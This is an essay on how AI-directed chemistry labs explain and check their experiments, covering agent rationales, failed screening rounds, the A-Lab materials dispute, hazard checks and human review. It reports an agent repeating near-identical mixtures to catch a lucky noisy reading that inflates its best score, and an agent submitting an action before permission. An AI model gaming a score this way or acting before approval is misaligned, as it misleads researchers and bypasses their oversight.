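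El Agente Estructural is a language-model agent that builds and edits three-dimensional molecular structures. Its developers claim that its stated rationales make it explainable. The rationales do make its work easier to review. If the agent writes that it replaced a hydrogen with a methyl group, a chemist can check the new structure. Its reason for the replacement is harder to verify and would need the kind of test that researchers ran on Chem-R. Without such a test, the agent is explainable only in the sense that it gives plausible explanations.

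### The records of an optimiser and an agent

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, gave the same task to a Bayesian optimiser and a language-model agent, so readers can compare what is open to inspection in each. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dyes with water, and an instrument measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The aim was to match the absorbance of a target mixture within 48 attempts. Each method had one run at each of three targets.

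The optimiser began with 12 random mixtures. It then fitted a Gaussian process for each wavelength and chose the other 36 mixtures with a version of expected improvement. The agent, Claude Opus 5, saw all previous results and could write and run Python code before choosing the next mixture. The researchers called the inputs x and the measurements y, and didn't tell the agent that it was mixing colours.

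| Target | Attempts needed by the optimiser | Attempts needed by the agent | Times the agent ran code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 13 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 | 33 |

The agent was faster each time, but it matched two targets before the optimiser would have finished its random mixtures, so part of its advantage may come from a better start. In every run, the agent tried equal volumes of the four liquids and then each liquid alone. Qin and colleagues accept that firmer conclusions would need more experiments.

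The agents in the shuffled-data test described earlier evidently relied on prior knowledge, but hiding the nature of the task made it much harder to do so here. The agent knew nothing about the dyes and the target was chosen at random, so it is very unlikely to have done so well without using the measurements.

The optimiser's choices are easier to reconstruct. A researcher with the measurements, settings and random seed can refit the three Gaussian processes and calculate the score of the chosen mixture or any alternative. For target 3, where the optimiser settled on a narrow range of reddish mixtures, this would show whether other mixtures scored poorly or the optimiser had failed to search them properly. The scores wouldn't describe the optimiser's strategy in words, and the first 12 mixtures were drawn at random, so there is no further reason for them.

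Qin and colleagues saved the agent's responses, which include a rationale for each mixture. The researchers also describe how the agent fitted straight lines and several kinds of curve, checked whether the measurements were drifting, and changed its approach as results came in. They didn't test whether the rationales were faithful.

Where the agent ran code, a researcher can do part of that test. For example, the agent fitted several curves to the data before it matched target 3. A researcher could rerun the code and compare the mixture it identifies as best with the one the agent proposed. If they agree, the calculation is a credible reason for the choice, although the agent's written explanation is still the only account of why it chose those curves.

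This check isn't possible for the successful attempt on target 1. The agent found a match on its tenth attempt and first ran code on its eleventh, when it printed a table of the data. The only record of why it chose the successful mixture is what it wrote.

The written record did show why the agent repeated nearly identical mixtures, which a list of scores might not have. The agent had concluded that the remaining error was mostly measurement noise, and it was trying to get a lucky reading. For target 3, it ran simulations to work out how best to do this. A lucky reading improves the best recorded score without improving the mixture, so a scientist who saw this in the log would know to stop the campaign or measure the best mixture again.

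For target 2, the two methods' final mixtures had similar absorbances at the three measured wavelengths but were visibly different colours. Qin and colleagues could see the difference in photographs of the plates. Neither the optimiser nor the agent had received these photographs, so neither record would have revealed the problem.

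## What goes wrong when the reason is missing or mistaken

Running an experiment for a wrong reason, or for no known reason, can cause four kinds of problems. The mixture may be dangerous in a way nobody foresaw. Robots may spend days on reactions that could never have worked. Researchers may announce a discovery that isn't real. Or the experiment may fail and teach researchers nothing, because they can't tell which idea the failure is evidence against.

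AI-directed laboratories have already produced a largely wasted round of experiments and a seriously disputed claim of discovery. They have also had uninformative failures, though the recorded ones are small. In the TEMPO project, for example, NMO gave poor yields, but the copper levels were too high to test the model's hypothesis. Larger cases probably exist, but laboratories seldom publish failures they can't explain.

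There doesn't seem to be a published case of an AI-chosen experiment causing a fire, an explosion or an injury. This is only mildly reassuring, because few laboratories run such experiments and many of those that do work with very small amounts of chemicals.

### An incompatible pair in nearly every experiment

In October 2026, Google DeepMind and Molecule.one, the company that ran the TEMPO screens, tried to have AI come up with a new reaction and test it. They combined Google's Gemini 4 Argon model with Molecule.one's system, Maria. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the project in detail, based on a TechCrunch report.

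Work began on 2 October. The researchers gave the system only loose guidance, such as to look for valuable new reagents that could enable new reactions. They also asked for a "one-pot" procedure, in which every step takes place in the same container, to keep the cost down. Within three days the system had produced an idea and a detailed plan.

Gemini and Maria proposed joining two pieces of carbon skeleton through a nitrogen atom and then deleting the nitrogen, all in one pot. An amine and an aldehyde, both very common starting materials, join easily through the amine's nitrogen in a standard reaction called reductive amination. If chemists can then delete the nitrogen and close the gap, the two pieces are bonded carbon to carbon. Chemistry World's *Nitrogen deletion reaction offers ‘new way to think about molecular editing’* describes how Mark Levin's laboratory at the University of Chicago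 had earlier deleted nitrogen in this way using an unusual amide. The goal was sensible because many medicines contain the kind of structure that results.

On 12 October, Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, each with two different starting compounds. Chemists reviewed and changed the plan. The robots started two days later, and Maria finished analysing the data six days after that. Some promising intermediates had formed, but the nitrogen had not come out as planned.

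Chemists then examined the products and traced the problem to two ingredients that reacted badly with each other and were present in nearly all of the 384 experiments. IT之家 quotes the project's preprint, *Near Autonomous Discovery of One-pot Carbon–Carbon Bond Formation*, as stating that neither the human researchers nor Gemini and Maria had noticed the incompatibility beforehand. The press accounts don't name the two ingredients, so their readers can't easily judge how foreseeable the reaction was.

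One of the planned experiments had worked. According to IT之家, it used neither of the clashing ingredients, while UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* mentions the absence of only one. Either way, the clash could not have happened in that well. The chemists ran some confirming experiments themselves, then asked Gemini and Maria to plan another automated round that replaced the troublesome ingredient and changed other conditions. In that round, 37 of 96 experiments succeeded. In the last round, six of seven one-pot experiments gave the intended product, and by 1 November the researchers had shown that the reaction works with a wide range of starting compounds.

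These counts don't measure how much the clash harmed the results. Several conditions changed between the 384 experiments and the 96, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the replacement, and the researchers ran the last seven after two rounds of learning what worked. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that most of the products don't appear in exactly that form in two large commercial catalogues of compounds. That counts in favour of the reaction, but it isn't evidence of how well the system planned.

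Molecule.one (2025) reported that its laboratory was running 12,000 microlitre-scale reactions a week, so the 384 wasted reactions would be about 3 per cent of a week's work. The loss of time was larger, because the first round and its analysis took six days of a month-long project. A laboratory with slower experiments would have lost more time. The catalysis campaign described earlier was limited to 160 experiments, and the same kind of mistake could have used up all of them.

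In *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, Molecule.one says in its summary of the project that Gemini 4 and Maria "conceived and validated" the process in 31 days. The company calls the work "near-autonomous", but someone who reads only the summary would not learn that people worked out why the first round had failed.

### Why reviewing the plan did not help

The system had set out what to make and how, and chemists had read the plan closely enough to revise it, but the error remained. A more faithful account of the model's reasoning would probably not have changed this. The clash had evidently played no part in that reasoning, so an accurate account would not have pointed the chemists to it.

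A rationale normally describes the intended reaction, but incompatibilities come from unintended reactions, and many more of those are possible. Among n ingredients there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose a procedure has three steps with four new ingredients in each. If chemists purify the product after every step, the new ingredients mix only within their own step, which makes 6 pairs per step and 18 altogether. If all three steps take place in one pot, all 12 ingredients can mix, which makes 66 pairs, not counting by-products. A plan could give the correct purpose of each of the 12 ingredients without addressing most of these pairs.

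The request for a one-pot procedure may therefore have made this kind of mistake more likely. But the two ingredients may have belonged to the same step, in which case they would have been incompatible in any version of the procedure.

The researchers also found that the system hallucinated when it interpreted papers it had cited. A chemist can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the claim with the cited paper. Neither press account connects these errors with the failed round, and they might have done no damage. But they show that a written rationale helps reviewers check the statements it contains. To notice that a statement is missing, reviewers have to think of it themselves.

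The researchers believe that more computing power would fix some of the system's faults, though they also think the methods behind such agents need a good deal of improvement. More computing power may help with incompatible pairs, since software can easily work through a list of 66 that a person would find tedious.

### What a failure counts against

The researchers learned something from the first round, but they came close to learning very little. Nearly every well contained the same pair of ingredients, so the failures had at least two possible explanations. The proposed reaction might not work at all, or those two ingredients might be preventing it.

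Suppose a chemist considers these explanations equally likely at the outset. If every run that contains the pair would fail under both of them, then 383 failures leave the odds exactly where they were, and a further thousand would make no difference. Now take a single run without the pair. Say it has a 30 per cent chance of success if the idea is sound, and a 2 per cent chance of a misleading signal if it isn't. After a success,

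P(sound | success) = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.94

One well has done what the other 383 could not. (The percentages are invented, but the argument doesn't depend much on them.)

It was also lucky, because a failure in that one run would have lowered the probability that the idea was sound only from 50 to about 42 per cent, leaving the chemist unsure. Ten such runs, which would have taken up less than 3 per cent of the plate, would have been informative whether or not any succeeded. A sound idea would have produced at least one success about 97 per cent of the time, and ten failures would have cut the probability that it was sound to around 3 per cent.

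Nobody suspected this pair, so nobody could have set aside ten wells for it. The more general precaution is to avoid putting any one combination in nearly every experiment. A planner that strongly favours one recipe will tend to repeat it and vary only the details, as will an optimiser narrowing in on a high yield.

The stated plan had not prevented the failure, but it probably helped the chemists diagnose it. The plan was to join the molecules first and delete the nitrogen second, so when the chemists found intermediates with the nitrogen still in place, they had reason to examine the deletion step. A final yield of zero would not have told them which step to examine. They also had the products to analyze. If the laboratory had kept only the scores, they would have had to repeat some of the experiments before they could diagnose them.

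### The A-Lab's new materials

Gemini and Maria's mistake showed up as a failure. In the better-known case of the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, an alleged mistake looked like success.

In 2023, Berkeley Lab announced that the A-Lab had produced 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted during 17 days of independent operation. A human researcher may need months to make one, the lab said. The targets were inorganic compounds whose stability scientists had calculated in advance, using data from the Materials Project, a public database, and from Google DeepMind's GNoME. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other software then identified each product from the way it scattered X-rays.

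Two chemists, Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, examined the products with several colleagues and published a critique in PRX Energy in 2024. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in a *disordered* form.

The difference between ordered and disordered compounds is central to the dispute. Imagine a crystal built from layers 4.0 ångströms apart, with equal numbers of two metals, A and B. In the ordered version, layers of A alternate with layers of B. In the disordered version, A and B are scattered at random through every layer. The chemical formula is the same. X-rays reflect strongly at angles given by Bragg's law,

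λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance over which the structure repeats, and 2θ is the angle through which the X-rays are deflected. With a common laboratory source (λ = 1.54 ångströms), both versions give a peak at about 22°. In the ordered version the pattern repeats only every second layer, so d is 8.0 and there is an extra peak at about 11°. If that peak is missing, the evidence for the ordered compound is missing too. The extra peak can be very faint when A and B have similar numbers of electrons, so software that scores the overall fit may hardly register its absence.

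The critics objected to both how the materials were chosen and how they were identified. They said the calculations had assigned every element its own fixed positions, and so predicted ordered compounds where the real materials are often disordered. The automated analysis of the X-ray patterns, which they considered too unreliable to use unsupervised, then identified products as the predicted compounds on inadequate evidence. They objected much less to the synthesis itself, since the robots had mixed and heated the intended powders and made some product.

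Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the team had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and he accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns to a higher standard. This is a fair defence of the robotics but a weak defence of the word "new", the part of the claim that had attracted the most attention, because it depended entirely on the analysis.

The reported count has also changed. IT之家's December 2026 account of the Gemini project mentions the A-Lab in passing and gives its result as 36 materials out of 57, without explaining the change. That would lower the success rate from 71 to 63 per cent. It would not settle the dispute, because the critics objected to how the materials counted as successes had been identified, and a new count does not address that.

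Scientists could inspect the A-Lab's reasons by looking up the calculation that predicted each target would be stable. The problem was that the calculation assumed an ordered structure, and the same assumption could affect how the result was interpreted. If software compares an X-ray pattern only with ordered structures, the best match will be an ordered structure, and the prediction will seem to have come true. A mistaken reason can therefore help produce the evidence that appears to confirm it. In the Gemini project, by contrast, the failure was hard to mistake for success because the products still contained a nitrogen atom that they should have lost.

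An unnoticed false claim can also do damage later, because databases collect reported materials and reactions, and researchers train new models on them. The Molecular Transformer's training data, for example, included an incorrect reaction.

### The case for experiments without a reason

A laboratory need not refuse an experiment just because it lacks a sound rationale. Chemists have never required one, and some of their most valuable results came from trying large numbers of things.

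Around 1910, Alwin Mittasch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF tested thousands of catalysts for making ammonia. A sample of Swedish iron ore did unexpectedly well, and they traced this to impurities. They began adding impurities on purpose, and iron with a little aluminium oxide and potassium became the industrial catalyst. Scientists explained in detail how it works only decades later. If Mittasch had needed a mechanism for every sample before testing it, he probably wouldn't have tested the ore.

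As with the first points of an optimisation campaign, the reason for such a screen applies to the whole set, not to any one sample. At the scale of current projects, scientists could hardly review a separate reason for each sample. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 and the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40 per cent compared with an earlier benchmark from a Stanford laboratory. Reading a rationale for each mixture, at one minute apiece, would have taken a scientist more than 600 hours.

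The stronger objection to demanding reasons is that it filters out surprising experiments. Reviewers approve proposals that make sense to them, and those mostly fit what chemists already know. TEMPO got into the first screen as an uncertain probe, and a rule that admitted only confident predictions would have excluded it.

In 2021, chemists at the University of Glasgow described a robot designed to look for unexpected results. It searched for *reactivity*, meaning any sign that a mixture had turned into something else, rather than for a particular product or yield. A neural network detected reactivity from the instruments' measurements, without needing information about what was in the flask. The system learned which combinations tended to react and used that to pick more. In the three senses of "why" used earlier, the robot's selections had a reason, because the model predicted a reaction,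 but no mechanism or intended product.

The chemists gave the robot 15 starting substances and a budget of 1,018 reactions. Some of the reactions it found were well known, others were new but of a kind that a chemist might have predicted, and a few were neither. In the most striking of these few, several molecules of a familiar reagent called TosMIC combined with one another in a cascade that formed five new carbon–carbon bonds. The yield was 47 per cent before anyone had tried to improve it. The researchers later judged the reaction to be intrinsically unpredictable. That may be too strong, since they could analyse it once they had seen it, but it is hard to imagine anyone writing a convincing proposal for it in advance.

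A surprising result needs more checking than an expected one. The Glasgow robot's network could detect only that a reaction had occurred, so people had to isolate the product and identify it. Proposing an experiment without a reason seems defensible when somebody does this checking afterwards. The A-Lab, by contrast, had good computational reasons for its targets but, if its critics are right, did too little checking.

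When a plate takes only 3 per cent of a week, running another may seem a better use of time than finding out why the last one failed. If the chemists at Molecule.one had moved on in this way, the next 384 experiments might well have contained the same two ingredients.

### How far small amounts protect the laboratory

The argument for screening without reasons assumes that a failed experiment does little harm. This is true of most failures, but some are violent, and a readable reason doesn't guarantee that an experiment is safe. For decades, chemists have used sodium hydride, a strong base, in a solvent called DMF. Many published procedures include the combination, although it can decompose violently if it gets too warm. A recommender that works from precedents could propose this mixture and cite many real reactions in support. The explanation would accurately reflect why the recommender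 proposed the experiment, but it wouldn't protect the chemist running it.

A robot that searches for reactivity raises the same worry more directly, because violent reactions also count as reactivity. In Glasgow, people had chosen the 15 substances beforehand, which limited what the robot could find.

The other common limit is size. Suppose a reaction gives off 100 kilojoules per mole and the mixture contains 1 mole per litre. A 10-microlitre drop would release 1 joule of heat, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, while a 1-litre flask would release 100,000 joules. The drop also loses heat much more easily because it has about 46 times as much surface for its volume. The amount of gas released also grows with the volume of the mixture. In nitrogen deletions of the kind Levin developed, the nitrogen leaves as a gas, and one mole of it fills about 24 litres at room temperature.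 The drop would release about a quarter of a millilitre, which might lift the seal on a well, while the flask would release 24 litres, enough to burst it if it were closed.

Running reactions in tiny drops on a plate can keep a serious mistake from hurting anyone, but it can also hide the mistake. If no heat escaped, a drop and a flask of the same reaction would both warm by about 50 °C in a typical organic solvent. But the drop stays close to the temperature of the plate, and the instruments may record only a good yield. The heating may go unnoticed until a chemist, encouraged by that yield, repeats the reaction at a larger scale.

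Hazards can also arise outside the wells, where volumes are larger. Robots usually dispense from stock solutions much larger than any single reaction, so a plan that premixes two incompatible ingredients creates a hazard at that larger scale. Waste can also react. If a laboratory ran 12,000 reactions a week at 10 microlitres each and emptied every well into the same bottle, it would collect 120 millilitres of mixed chemicals a week, in combinations that had never been proposed or scored by a model.

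## Checks before an experiment is run

An experiment's plan lists the substances, amounts and temperatures, which largely determine how dangerous the experiment is. Chemists can therefore check a plan for many hazards without knowing why a model proposed it. But each check detects only certain problems, and some detect only mistakes in a robot's instructions.

### Limits on the search

The first check happens before the software proposes anything. Researchers decide which substances it may use and set a range for each variable, as the Glasgow chemists did when they chose their robot's 15 starting substances. Software can enforce these limits exactly, whatever kind of model makes the proposals.

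Separate limits on each variable can still allow a dangerous combination. Suppose a reaction releases 100 kilojoules per mole, and the researchers allow temperatures up to 80 °C and concentrations up to 1 mole per litre in dioxane, which boils at 101 °C. If no heat escaped, the mixture would reach

T_max = T + cΔH / (ρC)

where T is the starting temperature, c is the concentration, ΔH is the heat released per mole, ρ is the solvent's density and C is its specific heat capacity. At 1 mole per litre the temperature would rise by about 55 °C, so a run that started at 80 °C could boil. Starting at 40 °C, or diluting the mixture to 0.2 moles per litre, would keep it below the boiling point. A limit on T_max would exclude the dangerous runs without ruling out every hot or concentrated one. But someone has to supply ΔH, which is often unknown for a new reaction, and the formula leaves out any second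 reaction that begins as the mixture warms.

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) describe how software at the University of Toronto enforced limits on a language-model agent. The agent chose which of 28 reaction mixtures to measure next. A researcher approved the campaign once, including the measurement method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells the agent could use. Software then checked each request before it reached the instrument. In the first 52 minutes, the software automatically refused requests 12 times, once because the agent tried to submit an injection before the researcher had given it permission to act. Later the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

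The campaign's limits could be changed without going through the approval procedure. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the maximum number of injections from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign record. This was harmless here, but in another laboratory someone could raise a limit on temperature or quantity in the same way.

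The software checked, for example, that the sample existed and that the method was on an approved list. It did not check whether the substances in a well were dangerous together. Experimental chemists had reviewed the design of the screen beforehand.

### Compatibility tables

CAMEO Chemicals, a free database from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, can help check whether chemicals are dangerous to mix. The user enters only a list of substances, and the software assigns each one to one or more reactive groups, such as amines or strong oxidising agents. It then looks up every pair of groups in a table and warns if mixing them could cause a hazard, such as releasing heat or a toxic gas.

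Software can check a whole screen this way because it needs to look up each pair of substances only once. A screen that uses 40 substances has 780 pairs, however many reactions the laboratory runs. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a design that builds such tables into a simulation of the laboratory. Before the robot moves, the simulation rejects hazardous combinations and plans that would overfill a container.

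A table of pairs can miss a hazard that needs three ingredients, such as two substances that react violently only when a metal catalyst is present. It also can't include a by-product that nobody expected. And because it works with groups of substances, it flags many reactions the chemist intends. If it flagged 5 per cent of the 780 pairs, the chemist would have 39 warnings to read and might start dismissing them.

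These tables are also designed to flag dangerous combinations, not ones that merely ruin the experiment, so they might not have flagged the clash that spoiled Gemini and Maria's first round.

### Thermal tests and small trials

Laboratories can use *differential scanning calorimetry* to measure the heat that a mixture releases. An instrument slowly heats a few milligrams of the mixture in a sealed container and records the heat given off at each temperature. A large release not far above the planned temperature is a warning, even if nobody knows which reaction caused it or why the model proposed the experiment.

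Heating a sample for this test from 25 to 400 °C at 5 °C a minute takes 75 minutes. Molecule.one's laboratory was running 12,000 reactions a week, and one instrument would need about 20 months of continuous work to test a single week's reactions. Laboratories therefore have to choose what to test, and the most sensible candidates are stock solutions and reactions that a chemist is about to scale up. Because the heating is fairly quick, a decomposition may seem to begin at a higher temperature than it would in a flask kept warm for hours. The heat measurement also doesn't identify toxic gases.

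Chemists can also increase the size of a reaction in steps, for example from 10 microlitres to 1 millilitre and then to 100 millilitres. If they keep a thermometer in the mixture, they can notice unexpected heating at an intermediate step and stop before trying a larger volume.

Small trials can also save material. A trial of eight reactions would use about 2 per cent as much material as a full plate of 384, but the laboratory would have to wait for the results before running the plate. If all eight failed, the chemists would know that something was wrong but might not know what. They would also need to confirm any success, because OpenAI points out that very small experiments can produce artefacts that disappear at a larger scale.

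### Software that reviews the plan

Software can also check whether a plan does what the scientist asked. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Its system, also called AutoLabs, uses language models to turn a written description of an experiment into instructions for the Big Kahuna, a robot that dispenses, heats and stirs samples. People had already chosen the experiments, so the system only had to plan them correctly.

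The researchers tested 20 configurations of AutoLabs, running each one ten times on five experiments. The experiments ranged in difficulty from a set of calibration samples to a timed reaction that used more than one plate. The configurations differed in whether they had one agent or several, used a reasoning model (o3-mini), had calculation tools, and checked their own work. The researchers compared each plan with an expert's version, scoring the steps and the amounts in each vial separately.

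In a *guided* self-check, the language model reviews the plan against seven criteria in turn, such as whether the units are right and whether the heating steps allow enough time. In an *unguided* self-check, it looks for mistakes anywhere in the plan and can repeat the review up to five times. Guided checks made the steps more accurate. Unguided checks were better for the amounts, reducing the error by 37 per cent for a single agent without a reasoning model and by more than half for the other types of system. However, unguided checks made the steps less accurate, mainly by splitting the addition of water into several unnecessary steps.

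The comparison was not entirely fair because the unguided checks always used a reasoning model. Panapitiya and colleagues think this probably accounts for much of the improvement in the amounts.

One experiment shows the kind of mistake such a review needs to find. The robot had to add ethylene carbonate, which came as a 1 per cent solution. It needed 200 microlitres of this solution to make 500 microlitres of a mixture containing 0.4 per cent ethylene carbonate. The models without reasoning treated the solution as pure ethylene carbonate, which would mean adding only 2 microlitres. A chemist could find this error with a calculator, without knowing why the models made it.

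The best configuration overall combined several agents, a reasoning model, tools and guided checks. Its typical error in the amounts was about 3 per cent of the range in the expert's plans. The robot physically completed two of the five experiments (the calibration samples and a set of electrolyte solutions). All five ran successfully in a simulation, without the arms moving. The simulation confirms that the robot can follow the instructions, but not that the chemistry will work.

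Almost all the guided checks concern how the plan is written and carried out. Only the solvent check tests whether a choice suits the chemistry, so a correctly written plan for a dangerous mixture might pass. The language model receives the rules about the robot's abilities as prose instructions, and Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that it may not always follow them. Panapitiya told R&D World that the model tends to lose track of its instructions as a conversation gets longer, so the team divided the work among several agents.

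### Can language models recognise hazards?

A language model could also review the chemistry if it recognised hazards reliably. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o answered up to 87 per cent of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but when the models had to list the hazards in a scenario, none scored above 70 per cent. Listing hazards is closer to reviewing a plan, because a reviewer doesn't get a set of possible answers to choose from.

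On average, the models scored 70 per cent for the most common hazards but only 53 per cent for those caused by improper operation. They also did worse on chemistry than on biology or physics. GPT-4o-mini had the best overall score for identifying hazards, 68 per cent, partly because it wrote longer lists, which also give a chemist more to read. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o did better.

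Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better, but more recent tests still find weaknesses. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tested 13 models, and the leading ones generally did well on basic questions about molecules. The models did significantly worse at predicting reaction outcomes and choosing catalysts, where the questions were based on a laboratory's unpublished data. Their safety behaviour also varied with how the question represented a molecule. That is a serious weakness in a safety check, because a molecule is equally hazardous whether the plan gives its name or its SMILES string.

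*LABSHIELD* (2026), which tests safety reasoning with images as well as text, also reports significant deficiencies in how models interpret complex laboratory risks, partly because they have trouble recognising transparent equipment, including most glassware.

### Why chemists removed DMSO

OpenAI says chemists removed the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) from the TEMPO plan because they were concerned it could react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison.

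To make this correction, the chemists had to know how DMSO behaves with oxidants, but not why GPT-5.4 had chosen it. An accurate explanation might have been that DMSO dissolves both starting materials well, which wouldn't have helped them find the problem.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the chemists were worried about safety or about the results. Either concern would have been reasonable, because a strong oxidant can react violently with DMSO, and even a mild reaction would use up some of the oxidant and make the comparison with TEMPO unfair. A reviewer could find the first problem with a compatibility table, but would need to know what the experiment is meant to compare to notice the second. Knowing an experiment's purpose is therefore useful to a reviewer, even when the model's reason for choosing each ingredient isn't useful.

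### Human approval

Chemists can notice problems like this one without following a rule to look for them. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) lists checks for controlled chemicals and human approval before high-risk actions among the possible safety gates. How well approval works depends on how much time and attention people give it.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how long the chemists spent on each plan. The two rounds of the TEMPO project averaged 5,040 reactions, so a two-hour review of one round would allow less than 1.5 seconds per reaction. Reviewing each ingredient is more practical. If a round used 40 substances, the same two hours would allow three minutes for each. A chemist could find an unsuitable solvent but might miss a hazard that arises in only a few combinations.

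The AutoLabs tests show that even careful reviewers miss errors. Three people without chemical expertise answered the system's questions, and for the simple and moderately difficult experiments the resulting plans were less accurate than those AutoLabs produced alone. An expert in laboratory automation improved most of the plans but overlooked missing stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plate. The cap error could have mattered because that experiment heated mixtures containing methanol to 80 °C, above methanol's boiling point of 65 °C. The test included only one expert, so it can't show how often experts make such mistakes.

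People may also defer to the software. Zhou and colleagues report a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which more than 30 per cent had at least moderate trust in language models' suggestions. An earlier automated check could make a reviewer less careful. Suppose software catches 90 per cent of dangerous plans and a chemist catches 80 per cent of the rest, so that 2 per cent get through. If the chemist relaxes because the software has approved the plan, and catches only 30 per cent of the rest, 7 per cent get through.

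da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, argue in the journal Digital Discovery that oversight weakens as systems become more opaque. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people to deal with rare, serious failures while taking away the routine work that would keep them in practice. da Silva and colleagues add that people find it harder to judge when to intervene if they can't tell what a system is doing. They also worry that young chemists who work mainly with robots may never learn, for example, how a pipette feels when something is wrong.

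The point about practice is convincing, but it would also apply to a perfectly transparent system. The case against opacity is weaker, because the article is an opinion piece with no new data and its main example is the A-Lab, where scientists could look up the calculations behind each target. Its first example of successful collaboration between people and AI also seems to be the A-Lab, since the cited paper has the same title and lead author as the A-Lab study.

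A model's opacity is a bigger problem when a reviewer has to decide whether to continue a campaign. The reviewer can't tell from a list of reagents whether the optimiser is stuck, but an attribution from ShapleyBO might help.

### An advisor that alerts researchers

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago have built software to help with that decision. According to the University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs*, the advisor analyses results as they come in from a self-driving laboratory. If performance declines, it prompts the researchers to decide whether to change the strategy or the range of experiments being considered.

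The researchers used the advisor with Polybot, Argonne's self-driving laboratory, to develop a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons. It performed 150 per cent better than polymers made with the previous leading technique, and the researchers identified two factors behind the improvement. The university's account doesn't compare Polybot with and without the advisor, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the alerts.

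The advisor partly addresses Bainbridge's concern. Researchers don't have to watch every experiment, and they get some practice at making decisions during the campaign. But an alert triggered by declining performance won't reveal a mistaken reason when results are good. If a fresh bottle of catalyst had raised the yields of the phosphate runs, the advisor would not have raised an alert. It would also miss a mixture that gave an excellent yield while becoming dangerously hot, unless its measure of performance included temperature.

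Henry Chan, one of the project's leaders, said the interaction is still mostly one-way. The advisor gives people information they can choose to act on, but it doesn't yet learn from what they do.

### At the robot

An approved plan can still go wrong if the laboratory isn't in the state the plan assumes. *PREVENT* (2025) points out that robots have relatively few ways to tell whether a task is safe to start. They may not detect a missing vial or a badly placed rack, and the distance sensors that a mobile robot uses to navigate can't detect a small spill. Inspecting the equipment just before the robot starts can catch these problems, even if nobody knows why the model chose the experiment.

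Cameras can also monitor for hazards once work has begun. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for fires and missing protective equipment. In tests with data from a laboratory with three mobile robots, it was 97 per cent accurate at spotting possible hazards and 95 per cent accurate at deciding how to respond. A camera can help limit the damage from a fire, but it detects the fire only after the chemicals that caused it have been mixed.

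### A record that allows recalculation

Some questions come up only after an experiment, and answering them depends on what the laboratory saved beforehand. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) cites Canty and Abolhasani, who consider complete provenance necessary for the next phase of self-driving laboratories. A useful provenance record would contain at least the following.

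| Information to save | What researchers can do with it |
|---|---|
| All results available when the software made the choice, including failures | Refit the surrogate to the same data |
| Software versions, model settings and random seed | Repeat the calculation |
| Search limits and every change to them, with the time and the person responsible | See which experiments the software could have chosen |
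| Scores of the chosen experiment and its closest rivals | Confirm that the repeated calculation matches the original |
| A language model's exact version, prompts, output and tool calls | Read what it received and wrote, and rerun any code |
| Changes and approvals by people | Separate their decisions from the model's |
| Batch numbers and the amounts actually dispensed | Look for causes that the model had no input for |

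A researcher could use this record to refit the surrogate used to choose the potassium phosphate run and check that it gives the same prediction and scores. A different result would mean that the data, settings or software had changed. The researcher could also leave out the runs that used the fresh bottle of catalyst and see whether phosphate still ranked first. The calculation would fully explain the software's choice, but it would not show whether phosphate improves the reaction, or how.

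Liu and colleagues tested whether the agent could find the best mixture with fewer measurements. Their original campaign didn't show this because the researcher had asked for every well to be measured. They therefore gave the agent a simulated instrument that returned the saved results, and limited how many it could request. The agent measured the highest-yielding mixture at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

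A language model's choice is harder to recalculate. The laboratory can save the text, but the same prompt may produce a different proposal next time, and the company that runs the model may withdraw the version the laboratory used. If that happens, researchers can still read the stated reason but can no longer change the prompt to test whether the reason mattered.

### What the law requires

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US rules on laboratory safety require a laboratory to explain, before running an experiment, why a model proposed it. The AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". An optimiser built only to run a self-driving laboratory should be exempt.

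A general-purpose model such as GPT-5.4 is less likely to qualify, because OpenAI didn't develop it solely for research. Even so, choosing reagents isn't among the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants. The Act gives a right to an explanation to people significantly affected by certain decisions made with those listed systems, which doesn't cover a chemist who receives a recommended solvent. Software that acts as a safety component of the robot may face stricter rules.

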